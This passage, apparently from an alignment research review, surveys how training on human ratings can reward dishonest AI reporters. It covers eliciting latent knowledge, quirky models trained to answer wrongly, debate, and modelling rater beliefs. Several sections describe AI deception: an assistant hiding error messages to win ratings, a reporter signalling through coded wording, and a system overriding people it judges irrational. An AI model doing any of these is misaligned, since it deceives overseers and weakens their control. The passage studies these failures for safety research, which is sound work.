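Other pairs tested for particular mistakes, and the same kind of model often failed. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions preferred a blatantly disobedient reply when the prompt offered a bribe for it. For example, one prompt asks for an animal that barks and tells the responder not to answer in capitals, but says that doing so would earn $100. The models also favoured common misconceptions and the kinds of logical errors people make. Larger models did no better on average, although the largest was only about ten times the size of the smallest.

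The reward models probably didn't learn these human-looking mistakes from wrong labels. The training labels were mostly right, and a student who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with 94 per cent of them. Better evidence comes from comparing the models' choices with a simple rule of picking whichever response the pretrained model assigned a higher probability. The choices matched this rule on 70 per cent of test examples but were right on only 66 per cent. The rule could favour these mistakes because internet text often repeats misconceptions and seldom describes people turning down $100 to follow an instruction about capitals.

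Clymer and colleagues found little support for the idea that models learned to prefer probable text because it was usually correct in training. The correlation between how strongly models preferred probable text and how well that preference had worked in training was only 0.2. They suggest instead that reward models more easily learn traits common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable manner, but they consider their evidence for this weak.

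Human-like mistakes can appear off distribution even when the labels are good. This supports Christiano and colleagues' prediction that perfect labels wouldn't guarantee an honest reporter. The results don't show that the models were simulating a person, since a preference for familiar text would produce many of the same choices. Because the researchers designed these tests to expose failures, the results also don't show how often reward models fail in normal use.

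Clymer and colleagues then collected 15 difficult pairs and compared training methods. The best method used the average difference between the network's internal activity for good and bad responses, but it scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15. The standard method was more accurate on familiar questions (94 against 86 per cent) but improved less on unfamiliar ones, so a developer who compared the two on familiar questions would have picked the wrong one.

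### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the right one somewhere in its network. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors so that they could look for the correct answers inside the network. Training rewarded correct answers when the prompt mentioned Alice and answers that were wrong in a regular way when it mentioned Bob. For addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, he answers based on whether it lies east of Greenwich.

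The researchers created 12 datasets of this kind and trained eight language models on each, producing 96 quirky models. They then fitted linear probes to the models' internal activity, using only easy questions with Alice in the prompt. Such a probe might learn to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. These two answers are the same when the prompt names Alice, just as the direct translator and the human simulator agree wherever people judge correctly, but they differ when it names Bob.

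Mallen and colleagues tested the probes on hard questions with Bob in the prompt, which were off distribution in both difficulty and name. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, while those trained and tested on Alice's scored 0.87. The best kind of probe trained on easy questions for Alice scored 0.79 on hard questions for Bob, recovering 75 per cent of the gap between those two scores. When the questions did not get harder, the figure was 89 per cent. Probes that followed the models' output would have recovered almost none of the gap.

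The best method recovered 92 per cent of the gap for hemispheres but only 40 per cent for science questions. Probes in the middle of the network usually gave the true answer, while those near the end sometimes switched to Bob's answer when the model's output did. Both could be equally accurate on Alice's questions, so Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer whose probe is nearly as accurate as the best one.

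Burns and colleagues also found that training a student model on a weak supervisor's flawed labels can make correct answers easier to extract from the student. On some of their language datasets, a linear probe fitted to correct labels was right 72 per cent of the time before this training. A new linear probe, also fitted to correct labels, was right 78 per cent of the time afterwards.

The quirky models are an easier case than real raters because the name in the prompt indicates which kind of answer to give, and the model also trains on correct answers to the same kinds of question. Keeping the truth and Bob's rule separate therefore helps it in training. With real raters, nothing marks which labels are wrong, and if everyone gets a question wrong, training never rewards the right answer. Most of the quirky models also learned through small changes to their weights. When the researchers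 retrained seven of the eight base models by adjusting all the weights, the best probe recovered 69 per cent of the gap, compared with 76 per cent for the same seven with small changes.

### Does training in honesty carry over?

Later experiments test Christiano's original question on models that already have the relevant knowledge. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) collects a range of settings in which models state things they believe to be false. Prompts that encourage honesty and training on general examples that discourage deception were among the best remedies. The training examples were not specific to the lies in the tests, so some honesty carried over to new situations.

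The forum post *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* trained some models to finish a piece of reasoning with the answer it supported and others to finish with the opposite answer. For example, if the reasoning slightly favoured the view that a woman wrote a text, the first group learned to answer "female" and the second "male". The post then tested the models on unrelated material, including questions about subjects censored in China, popular misconceptions and sycophancy. If honesty were one general habit, the two groups should have moved in opposite directions, but both changed in the same way.

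The difference may come from the training data. Wang and colleagues used examples about deception, whereas a model could learn to give the opposite final answer as a rule for one odd task, much as the quirky models learned to give wrong answers for Bob.

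## Can human error be modelled and subtracted?

If raters score confident answers 0.8 points too high, a developer who knows this can subtract 0.8 from those scores before training. But the size of the error is hard to determine. A score of 5.8 could mean that the answer deserves 5.0 and the rater overrated it by 0.8, or that it deserves 5.8 and the rater made no mistake. More ratings of the same kind give a more precise estimate of the deserved score plus the error, but they don't separate the two.

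Christiano described the general problem in his post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Suppose a computer with unlimited computing power has a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. This is much easier than the task real systems face, but he thought even this version was still wide open.

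The table already predicts the person perfectly, so a more accurate model of behaviour wouldn't help. A system that copied the table would do exactly as well as the person. To do better, it needs to know which choices were mistakes, and Christiano expected a model of human mistakes to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. He thought a simple error model was good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational, but not for designing a city or running a company.

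### Correcting for known biases

In some cases, researchers know which biases to look for. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, studied people who make a plan and then give in to temptation. A standard formula for this divides the value of a reward that is d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, a choice between $100 and $110 a day later looks like this:

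| When the $100 is available | Value of $100 | Value of $110 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| In 30 days | 100 / 31 ≈ 3.23 | 110 / 32 ≈ 3.44 |
| Today | 100 | 110 / 2 = 55 |

A month ahead, the person prefers to wait for the $110, but when the day comes they take the $100.

Evans and colleagues applied the formula to simulated people walking to lunch. One person heads for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. The same chain has a branch slightly closer to the starting point, so this person probably wanted the café and gave in to temptation. Someone who foresaw the temptation would have taken a longer route around the shop.

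The researchers' program calculated how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error were, given the routes. After two visits to the doughnut shop and one to the café, it gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café. A version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the café visit only as random error.

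When 50 people saw the same three routes, 54 per cent chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is weak support because the result is compatible with an even split, and the test compares the program only with other people's guesses.

The program can also allow for false beliefs, which matter more for raters. Someone who walks past a closed noodle shop and eats at the café may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues similarly modelled people who plan only a little way ahead and revise as they go, so even a failed plan gives evidence of its goal. Methods like these can only find the kinds of error their designers thought to include.

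### Four explanations of the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without such a list. They describe a person with two functions. The reward function R gives a score to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. The planner p turns any reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour in every situation, π, is then

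p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce π whatever reward function it is given.

Suppose a rater compares clips of a real grasp and of an empty hand in front of the ball. The rater picks the empty hand when the camera is in front, but the real grasp when the camera is at the side. At least four explanations fit these choices.

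| Explanation | What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes mistaken | Real grasps | Picks what looks best, but misjudges depth from the front |
| Always right | The empty hand from the front, the real grasp from the side | Picks the best clip |
| Always wrong | The real grasp from the front, the empty hand from the side | Picks the worst clip |
| No goal | Nothing | Makes these choices whatever the goal |

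Trying more camera angles wouldn't rule out the last three explanations, because anyone can extend them to fit whatever the rater does next. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows how the person behaves in every situation, so no further observation could show which explanation is right.

The choice of explanation matters once a system acts on it. A system that treated the rater as always right would keep producing empty hands for the front camera, the copied mistake the method was supposed to remove. Treating the rater as always wrong would instead make it start producing empty hands for the side camera.

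Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show how bad the result could be. Regret is how far a system's results fall short of the best possible for the person's true goal. If nothing is known about how rational the person is, then whatever the system does, some possible goal would give it at least half the largest possible regret.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Let K stand for the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Running the true planner on the true reward function produces the person's behaviour, so

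K(behaviour) ≤ K(true planner and reward) + a small constant

The "always right" explanation takes the behaviour and adds a short rule, which gives a score of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. So

K("always right") ≤ K(behaviour) + a small constant

Together, these mean that the "always right" explanation is at most slightly longer than the true one. This holds even if the person's real goals and biases are the shortest way to describe their behaviour, because the "always right" explanation can include that description and add the rule. The same argument works for the "always wrong" and "no goal" explanations.

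Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the true explanation is considerably longer, because it has to say which behaviour is a mistake. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to say how much of each price was an error. People from different cultures disagree about such questions, and one person's answers can change with the order of the questions. This part of the argument isn't a proof, but the near tie is enough to keep us from identifying the true explanation by its simplicity.

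A reversed version of the true description is also about as simple, since it differs only by two minus signs. It describes someone who wants the opposite of what the real person wants, and who pursues every goal the way the real person would pursue its opposite.

People do judge each other's mistakes, and they often agree. Most would assume that someone who drops a glass didn't want to break it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they go wrong, and that people could not have learned these from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data.

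Some of the missing information might come from how a person reaches a decision. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one pair of cards would let him beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning would reveal her goal. However, to read that reasoning in a brain, researchers would need to know what each part of the brain represents.

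### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a few such assumptions help in learning a person's biases. Both of their methods assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. One also assumed that researchers know what the person wants on some tasks, and the other assumed that the person is close to optimal.

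In one study, simulated people moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and half of the twelve types also made random errors. A neural network learned to imitate how they planned. The researchers then searched for the rewards that would make the network produce the observed moves.

The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner earned using the inferred rewards. The first two methods trained the same kind of network to assume that people are optimal, or optimal apart from random errors.

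| Simulated person | Assume optimal | Assume random errors | Learn bias, some goals known | Learn bias, start from optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Overconfident, with random errors | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Impatient, with random errors | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |

Learning the bias did best on average, largely because each fixed assumption failed badly on some people. When a fixed assumption roughly fit a person, learning the bias helped little or did slightly worse. It helped most with impatient people who also made random errors, provided the researchers knew some of those people's goals.

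The network also planned less accurately than an exact formula. For an optimal person, the formula, which assumed nearly optimal choices, earned 98 per cent of the maximum, compared with 86 to 89 per cent for the learned planners. It also beat them on all the biased people who made no random errors, although its assumption was wrong for them. But it earned only 9 per cent when an otherwise optimal person made random errors. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, though they expected better planning networks to change this.

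They also tried learning the biases and rewards together without starting from an optimal planner. When the person acted optimally, this version predicted 72.4 per cent of moves in new grids, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started from an optimal planner. But the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum, compared with 88.5 per cent for the other version. It predicted moves better but had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. Christiano's argument suggests this can happen.

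Mistakes can also reveal preferences if researchers know what kind of mistakes they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their route doesn't reveal which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward.

Difficult decisions can be informative for a similar reason. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20 per cent. This suggests that the doctor considers a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every diagnosis were certain, the doctor's choices wouldn't reveal this trade-off. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that greater uncertainty makes preferences easier to identify in yes-or-no decisions like this one, and gives conditions under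 which this holds even if the person decides imperfectly. These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's because they rely on assumptions about how the person decides.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The raters who approved the fake grasp presumably wanted a real one, but had a misleading view. *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses raters like these by separating what they value from what they believe. Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s, and let B(s | o) be the probability a rater gives to s after observing o. The rater's score for o is the average value under those beliefs:

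score(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

where the sum runs over all the possible sequences. The rater then chooses between two observations according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Ordinary feedback training treats the choice as a judgment of what actually happened, so it learns to reward whatever looks good.

For example, suppose an assistant can hide error messages and succeeds in half its attempts to install software. A success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and not trying 0. The assistant averages (6 − 4) / 2 = 1 point per attempt if it shows its errors and (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5 if it hides them.

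After a hidden failure, the rater sees an empty log. A rater who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, and otherwise assumes the assistant didn't try, scores the log as 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. Hiding errors then appears to average (6 − 0.5) / 2 = 2.75 points, so training favours it. Training favours showing errors only if the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 80 per cent.

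Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, a suspicious rater may think the assistant did nothing. The assistant can then earn a better rating by printing a long log that the user doesn't want. The researchers call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

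The opposite of overjustification is deceptive inflation, in which a system looks better because raters overestimate its results. The main theorem in "When Your AIs Deceive You" covers cases where the behaviour that looks best to raters isn't the best. If events fully determine what raters see, a system trained to look as good as possible must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

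Correcting for the raters' beliefs helps, but it may not be enough even when those beliefs are known exactly. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Ratings can't show how much people mind that setting when nothing goes wrong, so an inferred goal could assign a very high value to using it in those cases. More generally, feedback can't distinguish G from G + D if D averages zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation. The researchers call the set of such differences the ambiguity.

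In four simulated tests with known beliefs, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that took the beliefs into account found it in three. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback left some ambiguity. They also constructed a case in which a goal that fits the feedback perfectly leads to worse behaviour than ordinary training.

### Modelling what raters believe

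*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater's beliefs using a limited set of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw, because real raters don't assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer. In this model, a rater's score is the sum of the features they think are present, each multiplied by how much they value it.

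Suppose a rater gives 2 points for valid code and takes away 5 for a security flaw. The three programs below are all valid.

| Program | Security flaw | What the rater believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No flaw | 2 |
| B | Yes | No flaw | 2 |
| C | Yes | Flaw | −3 |

A developer who assumes that the rater noticed every flaw has to fit one score for flawed programs to both B and C, which the rater scored differently. The best fit is −0.5, which makes the penalty for a flaw only 2.5 points. If the developer knows what the rater believed, B counts as a program without a flaw, and comparing it with C gives the correct penalty of 5. Without C, no score would reflect a flaw that the rater noticed, so any penalty would fit, even a negative one that makes flaws desirable.

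Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the feedback leaves no ambiguity. One sufficient condition is that the true features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features raters believed were present in the examples. Raters can therefore misjudge some examples, as long as they notice each relevant feature in enough different combinations. Knowledge about people's values can replace some of the examples. For instance, if children who like scary stories are known to dislike moral lessons to the same degree, a child's reaction to one reveals their reaction to the other.

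Modelling beliefs can separate what raters want from what they think happened, but to use the result, a developer also has to know which features are really present. To score B correctly, the developer has to know about the flaw that the rater missed. On questions people can't check, that information would have to come from the AI system, which brings back the problem of training a direct translator.

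Nobody has a full list of the features real raters use either. Lang and Forré prove that a larger model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback the true one can. If the larger model is also complete, the inferred values will be correct. But a larger model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so it may need more varied feedback.

They suggest using large pretrained models to estimate both the real features and what raters believe about them. The proposal is preliminary, and they hope it will lead to experiments. It draws on work with sparse autoencoders, which translate a network's internal activity into features people can interpret. One concern is that language models expect people to be more rational than they are, so the models might miss careless errors.

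### When the error model is slightly wrong

Any model of real raters will be somewhat inaccurate. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that this doesn't have to ruin the correction. If the true beliefs leave no ambiguity, and the error in the assumed beliefs is no larger than some sufficiently small number ρ, then

error in the inferred goal ≤ ρ × size of the true goal × Q

where Q depends on the raters' beliefs. Q can be large if those beliefs barely distinguish between behaviours that differ in value.

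In the security flaw example, suppose that raters notice only some flaws. The average score of a flawed program is then 2 minus 5 times the share they notice. A developer estimates the penalty for a flaw by dividing the drop in the average score by the share of flaws that raters are assumed to notice. The true penalty is 5 in every row.

| Flaws raters notice | Flaws the developer assumes they notice | Inferred cost of a flaw |
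|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 15% | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5% | 10.0 |

The developer's estimate is wrong by 5 percentage points each time, but this does far more damage when raters notice few flaws.

Leaving out a bias can be worse. Suppose that flawed programs tend to be shorter, and that raters overrate them by 0.6 points because they prefer short programs. If raters notice 10 per cent of flaws, flawed programs average 2 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.1, slightly more than safe ones. A developer who knows the 10 per cent figure but not the preference for short programs would conclude that a flaw makes a program worth 1 point more. If raters noticed half the flaws, the developer would still conclude that a flaw makes a program worse, but by 3.8 points instead of 5. The correction is least reliable where raters miss the most flaws, which is also where developers most need it.

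The theorem doesn't protect against assuming the wrong kind of error. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a system that assumes people are impatient might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. It could then delete the paper so that the student can write it again. Similarly, treating raters' errors as random increased the fake grasp's lead over the real one.

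A system that treats people as irrational may also have a reason to take decisions away from them. In a simple model by Armstrong and Mindermann, a system can replace a person's way of choosing with one that perfectly pursues the goal the system has inferred, and it scores higher by doing so whenever the person is not fully rational. If the inferred goal is wrong, the system may treat the person's objections as further mistakes.

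## Can training be made to favour the truth over the rater's view?

Subtracting a bias from people's ratings requires knowing what the bias is. Other remedies are meant to make training favour honest answers without requiring a detailed account of human error. Some improve the labels, others change which rule a model learns from the labels it gets, and a few look for the truth inside a model without using human labels.

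### Penalising only clear mistakes

When a model is trained to predict human answers exactly, the loss penalises even harmless differences in wording. Christiano and colleagues suggest a less strict loss. For each of the model's answers, the trainers generate an alternative and a person compares the two. The model's answer gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. If people never judge an honest answer to be unambiguously worse, the direct translator always has a loss of 0, and the human simulator can't get a lower loss by predicting people's habits of speech.

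The rule is too lenient when answers are probabilities. Suppose a reporter gives the diamond only a 10 per cent chance of staying in the vault, and it stays. A reporter that said 90 per cent looks better, but unlikely things happen, so the lower figure isn't unambiguously wrong. One possible solution is for the predictor to select one particular course of events, so that the reporter can give a definite answer about it.

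The forgiving loss relies on people knowing when they are unsure. Raters who can't make out a clip will decline to judge it, but raters who feel certain they saw a grasp will still reward the fake one. Christiano and colleagues would therefore also train an AI critic to point out ways a rater might be wrong. The critic doesn't have to prove that the hand is in front of the ball; if it mentions the possibility and the rater then withholds judgment, the mistake never becomes a label. Raters can withhold judgment often, as long as enough questions remain on which they are nearly certain to be right, perhaps with one error in a billion.

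An AI that can predict events, human judgments and the truth should be able to do the critic's job fairly easily, because it must already model human reasoning well. Christiano had given a related reason for optimism earlier in 2021. Suppose people count the chairs in a room and miss one hidden from view, then miss it again when they check a video. If the model hasn't detected the chair either, the wrong label gives the simulator no advantage. The label does harm only if the model has detected the chair and can predict that people will miss it, and such a model has the information it needs to explain the mistake.

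A critic might learn to invent convincing stories about how people went wrong instead of explaining their mistakes honestly. Christiano accepted that his training method wouldn't penalise stories that were plausible enough, but replied that it wouldn't favour them either. The outcome therefore depends on inductive bias.

Checking a billion labels this carefully would be expensive, so Christiano and colleagues also suggest rechecking only the labels that matter most. Influence functions estimate how much each training example changed a model's answer to a chosen question. If a few hundred mistakes can make training favour the simulator over the translator, as in the earlier calculation, those labels should have an unusually large effect on questions where the two disagree. Trainers could then relabel or delete them. This depends on mistakes being rare. If thousands of labels contain the same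 mistake, no single one will stand out, and people who recheck them may repeat it.

### A second labelling process

Christiano also proposed using careful labels to expose the mistakes in quick ones. In the quick process, a person at the scene answers a question about what is happening. In the careful process, people study camera footage, many witnesses' answers and other records, perhaps with help from AI systems, before giving their best answer. The trainers build a small dataset on which the quick answers are right, and a larger one that adds cases where the careful process caught a mistake. A model that predicts quick answers will get the added cases wrong.

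A model could still learn to predict the careful process instead of answering honestly. Christiano keeps his invented sizes of 1,000 bits for predicting quick answers and 10,000 for answering honestly, and adds 2,000 for predicting careful answers. To favour honest answering, he gives the model two outputs, one that answers the questions and one that can predict what a person would quickly say, and requires them to agree on the small dataset.

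If the answering output is honest, agreement means that the people in the world model must use words correctly. This supplies 10,000 bits of information about how people talk, which the world model needed anyway, so it offsets the bits needed to specify the honest rule. The table compares four combinations.

| Output that answers questions | Output that has to agree | Bits for both | Bits saved by agreement | Net cost |
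|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Predicts quick answers | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Predicts careful answers | Predicts careful answers | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Predicts careful answers | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Predicts careful answers | Predicts quick answers | At least 2,000 | Under 1,000 (assumed) | Over 1,000 |

Under Christiano's assumptions, training favours the honest combination, but he acknowledged that several of them could easily fail. One is that the careful process is harder to predict than the quick one. He hoped it would be if the careful labellers used AI systems as large as the model being trained, since a model can't easily simulate another of its own size.

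The follow-up post *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* describes several ways to get the savings without honesty. For example, a model could save bits by assuming that people never do some things that are complicated to predict, such as choosing to live for a million years. A revised version of the method requires agreement only on questions that people should understand. But a world model whose people understand nothing also meets that requirement, so meeting it no longer supplies any information about language, and the honest rule no longer saves bits. The post calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and describes it as basically fatal to the revised version.

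These attacks target the pair of outputs, and careful labels might still be useful in some other scheme. A more general objection appears in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which report on an early 2022 contest for ways to elicit latent knowledge, or get a model to report what it knows. Some entrants proposed training on a series of evaluators, each more careful than the last, so that the model would extrapolate to the truth. Suppose the evaluators are a person with a minute to think, a person with a day, and a team with a month. The model might instead learn to predict what a team with a year would conclude, which would fit the same labels if all the evaluators agree in training. It would then be fooled by anything that could fool such a team.

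Telling the model which evaluator gave each answer doesn't make training favour the truth. The model can learn what each kind of evaluator would say, but if someone asks for a perfect evaluator's answer, there is no real process for it to predict.

### Debate

Another way to improve human judgments is to have someone argue against them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate, in which two AI systems defend different answers and training rewards the one that a human judge decides gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the first system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the second recommends Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to be able to follow the exchange, even if they hadn't thought of passports themselves.

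Debate depends on people correcting a mistake once an opponent points it out. A judge with strong confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, may accept misleading evidence and ignore the reply that exposes it. A debater's best strategy would then be to exploit the bias. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate may improve on judges above some threshold of ability and amplify the weaknesses of judges below it, but offers this only as an intuition to test.

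In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a form of debate meant to tolerate some systematic errors. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it, and their arguments break down into simpler questions that a person answers. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may therefore replace the person's answers with his own on any set of questions up to that share. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds up whichever set he chooses.

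For example, suppose that ε is 1 in 1,000, and that Bob has to reject whole types of question, each making up 1 in 5,000 of the total. He can reject five types. If Alice has six arguments that share no types, at least one of them survives. If she has only one argument, Bob can defeat it even when her claim is true.

The protocol may therefore reject many true claims. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai compares it to debates about whether a particular computer program will ever stop. Questions relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of those about all programs, so Bob could reject every one of them. Wei Dai also asks how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. Irving replies that larger teams with more time and expertise could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until debates stopped being useful and then lower it slightly,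 though the resulting value would not be based on how often people are wrong.

ε also depends on which questions it is measured on. People might be wrong on only 1 in 1,000 of the questions they normally encounter, but if skilled debaters choose half their questions from that thousandth, people will be wrong half the time. Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, so they could measure ε on those instead. But those questions may be so strange that the raters, like the model, are off distribution, and nobody knows how reliable their answers are.

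Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and using it to decide which answers to reject. Developers could test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many answers, and Bob couldn't change his criteria to suit the argument. However, the copy might have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid this. He reports no experiments with the protocol.

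### Experiments with human judges

Michael and colleagues (2023) found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that human judges were more accurate when two experts debated than when a single expert argued for one answer. The single expert had an equal chance of arguing for the right or the wrong answer, so a judge who always trusted the expert would do no better than chance. When people know that an AI system is usually right, however, trusting it is a good strategy until it makes a serious mistake.

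Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested people in that position in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after talking to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The model was right 75 per cent of the time on its own, and the people who talked to it were right 69 per cent of the time. Those who also saw an argument from the model for each answer were right 73 per cent of the time, which wasn't significantly different from accepting the model's answer every time.

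In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They saw GPT-4's answers and could research them online. Half also received questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its argument. This guidance had no overall benefit. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing research, even when the answers were wrong.

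This suggests that giving raters more time and evidence may not remove systematic errors. However, the people in the study weren't experts in these subjects, and they never saw a debate in which each side could answer the other over several turns. Recchia and colleagues say we can learn little about such methods from their results.

They also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) in which people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model gets 70 per cent of any kind of question right. Together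 they would get

40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82

right, although the person would not have caught any of the model's mistakes on the other 60. Once the model also knew the 40 answers, the person would add nothing.

Critical review becomes harder if training has already removed the mistakes that people notice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation would leave AI-written safety research with the errors human reviewers are least likely to catch, along with errors unlike any that people make. The post of the same name adds that existing forms of debate may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. In the example with Bob, Alice's six arguments wouldn't protect her claim if they all depended on the same faulty measurement.

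### Penalties on the human simulator

Since perfect labels can't separate the simulator from the translator, Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would fall more heavily on the simulator. Training would minimise

error on the labels + λ × penalty

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. With perfect labels, the reporter with the lower penalty wins. They looked for a counterexample to each penalty, as they had for training on easy questions.

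A penalty on complexity fails when translating is more complicated than simulating a person, as it can be in the Game of Life example. Training a separate reporter for each question could help, because a translator that only has to find diamonds needs few concepts, while a simulator still needs a person's whole model of the vault. But if the predictor is large enough, even that translator could be more complicated than the simulator.

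Penalising computation time would favour the translator if it is faster than the simulator, but it may not be faster if the human reasoning needed in training is easy. Including extremely hard inferences, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, would not help, because the translator could not make them either. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about overcoming this counterexample than the one for complexity, because a cleverly designed dataset might contain inferences that are hard for the simulator but not for the translator.

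"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's calculation. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen tears some time later. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has worked it out. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the camera will show the tear, because this determines what people will believe.

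What people will believe can also become clear before the truth does. A careful thief might first tamper with the camera, then take the diamond only if nobody will ever find out. Once the tampering has succeeded, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet clear whether the thief will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it has computed either the truth or what people will believe can finish before the translator, and it will report that the diamond is safe.

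Another difference is that a translator is specific to one predictor, whereas a simulator needs only the predicted video and so could work with many. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters that work with too many predictors. A simulator could avoid this penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. This check would add little to the simulator if the predictor is easy to describe. For example, a predictor that simulates a vast number of atoms would be easy to describe if the atoms all obeyed the same few laws.

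Finally, trainers could look for inconsistencies between answers. If two break-ins are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that case looks suspicious. To pass such checks, a dishonest reporter would have to give answers that look consistent to people across many cases, which takes more work than imitating one answer at a time. But the work required depends on how well people can check, not on the size of the predictor, so if the predictor is large enough, giving consistent-looking answers could still be easier than translating the predictor.

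Christiano and colleagues call this last argument far from watertight, and think some consistency check might give the translator a large advantage. All the penalties target things that usually accompany simulation, such as slow calculation, so a dishonest reporter may be able to avoid those things without becoming honest. As with the vault example, the counterexamples don't show how often a penalty would fail in an ordinary network.

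### What the prize entries added

The contest received 197 proposals, and the Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A winning proposal had to overcome every counterexample already published. The center then described new counterexamples that the winning proposals did not overcome.

The largest group of winners proposed rewarding the reporter for answers that help a second AI system, for example to work out the predictor's internal state. An invented story about the vault should be less useful than the truth. But the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. Restricting the wording would prevent this, but the reporter could still pass on information through its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

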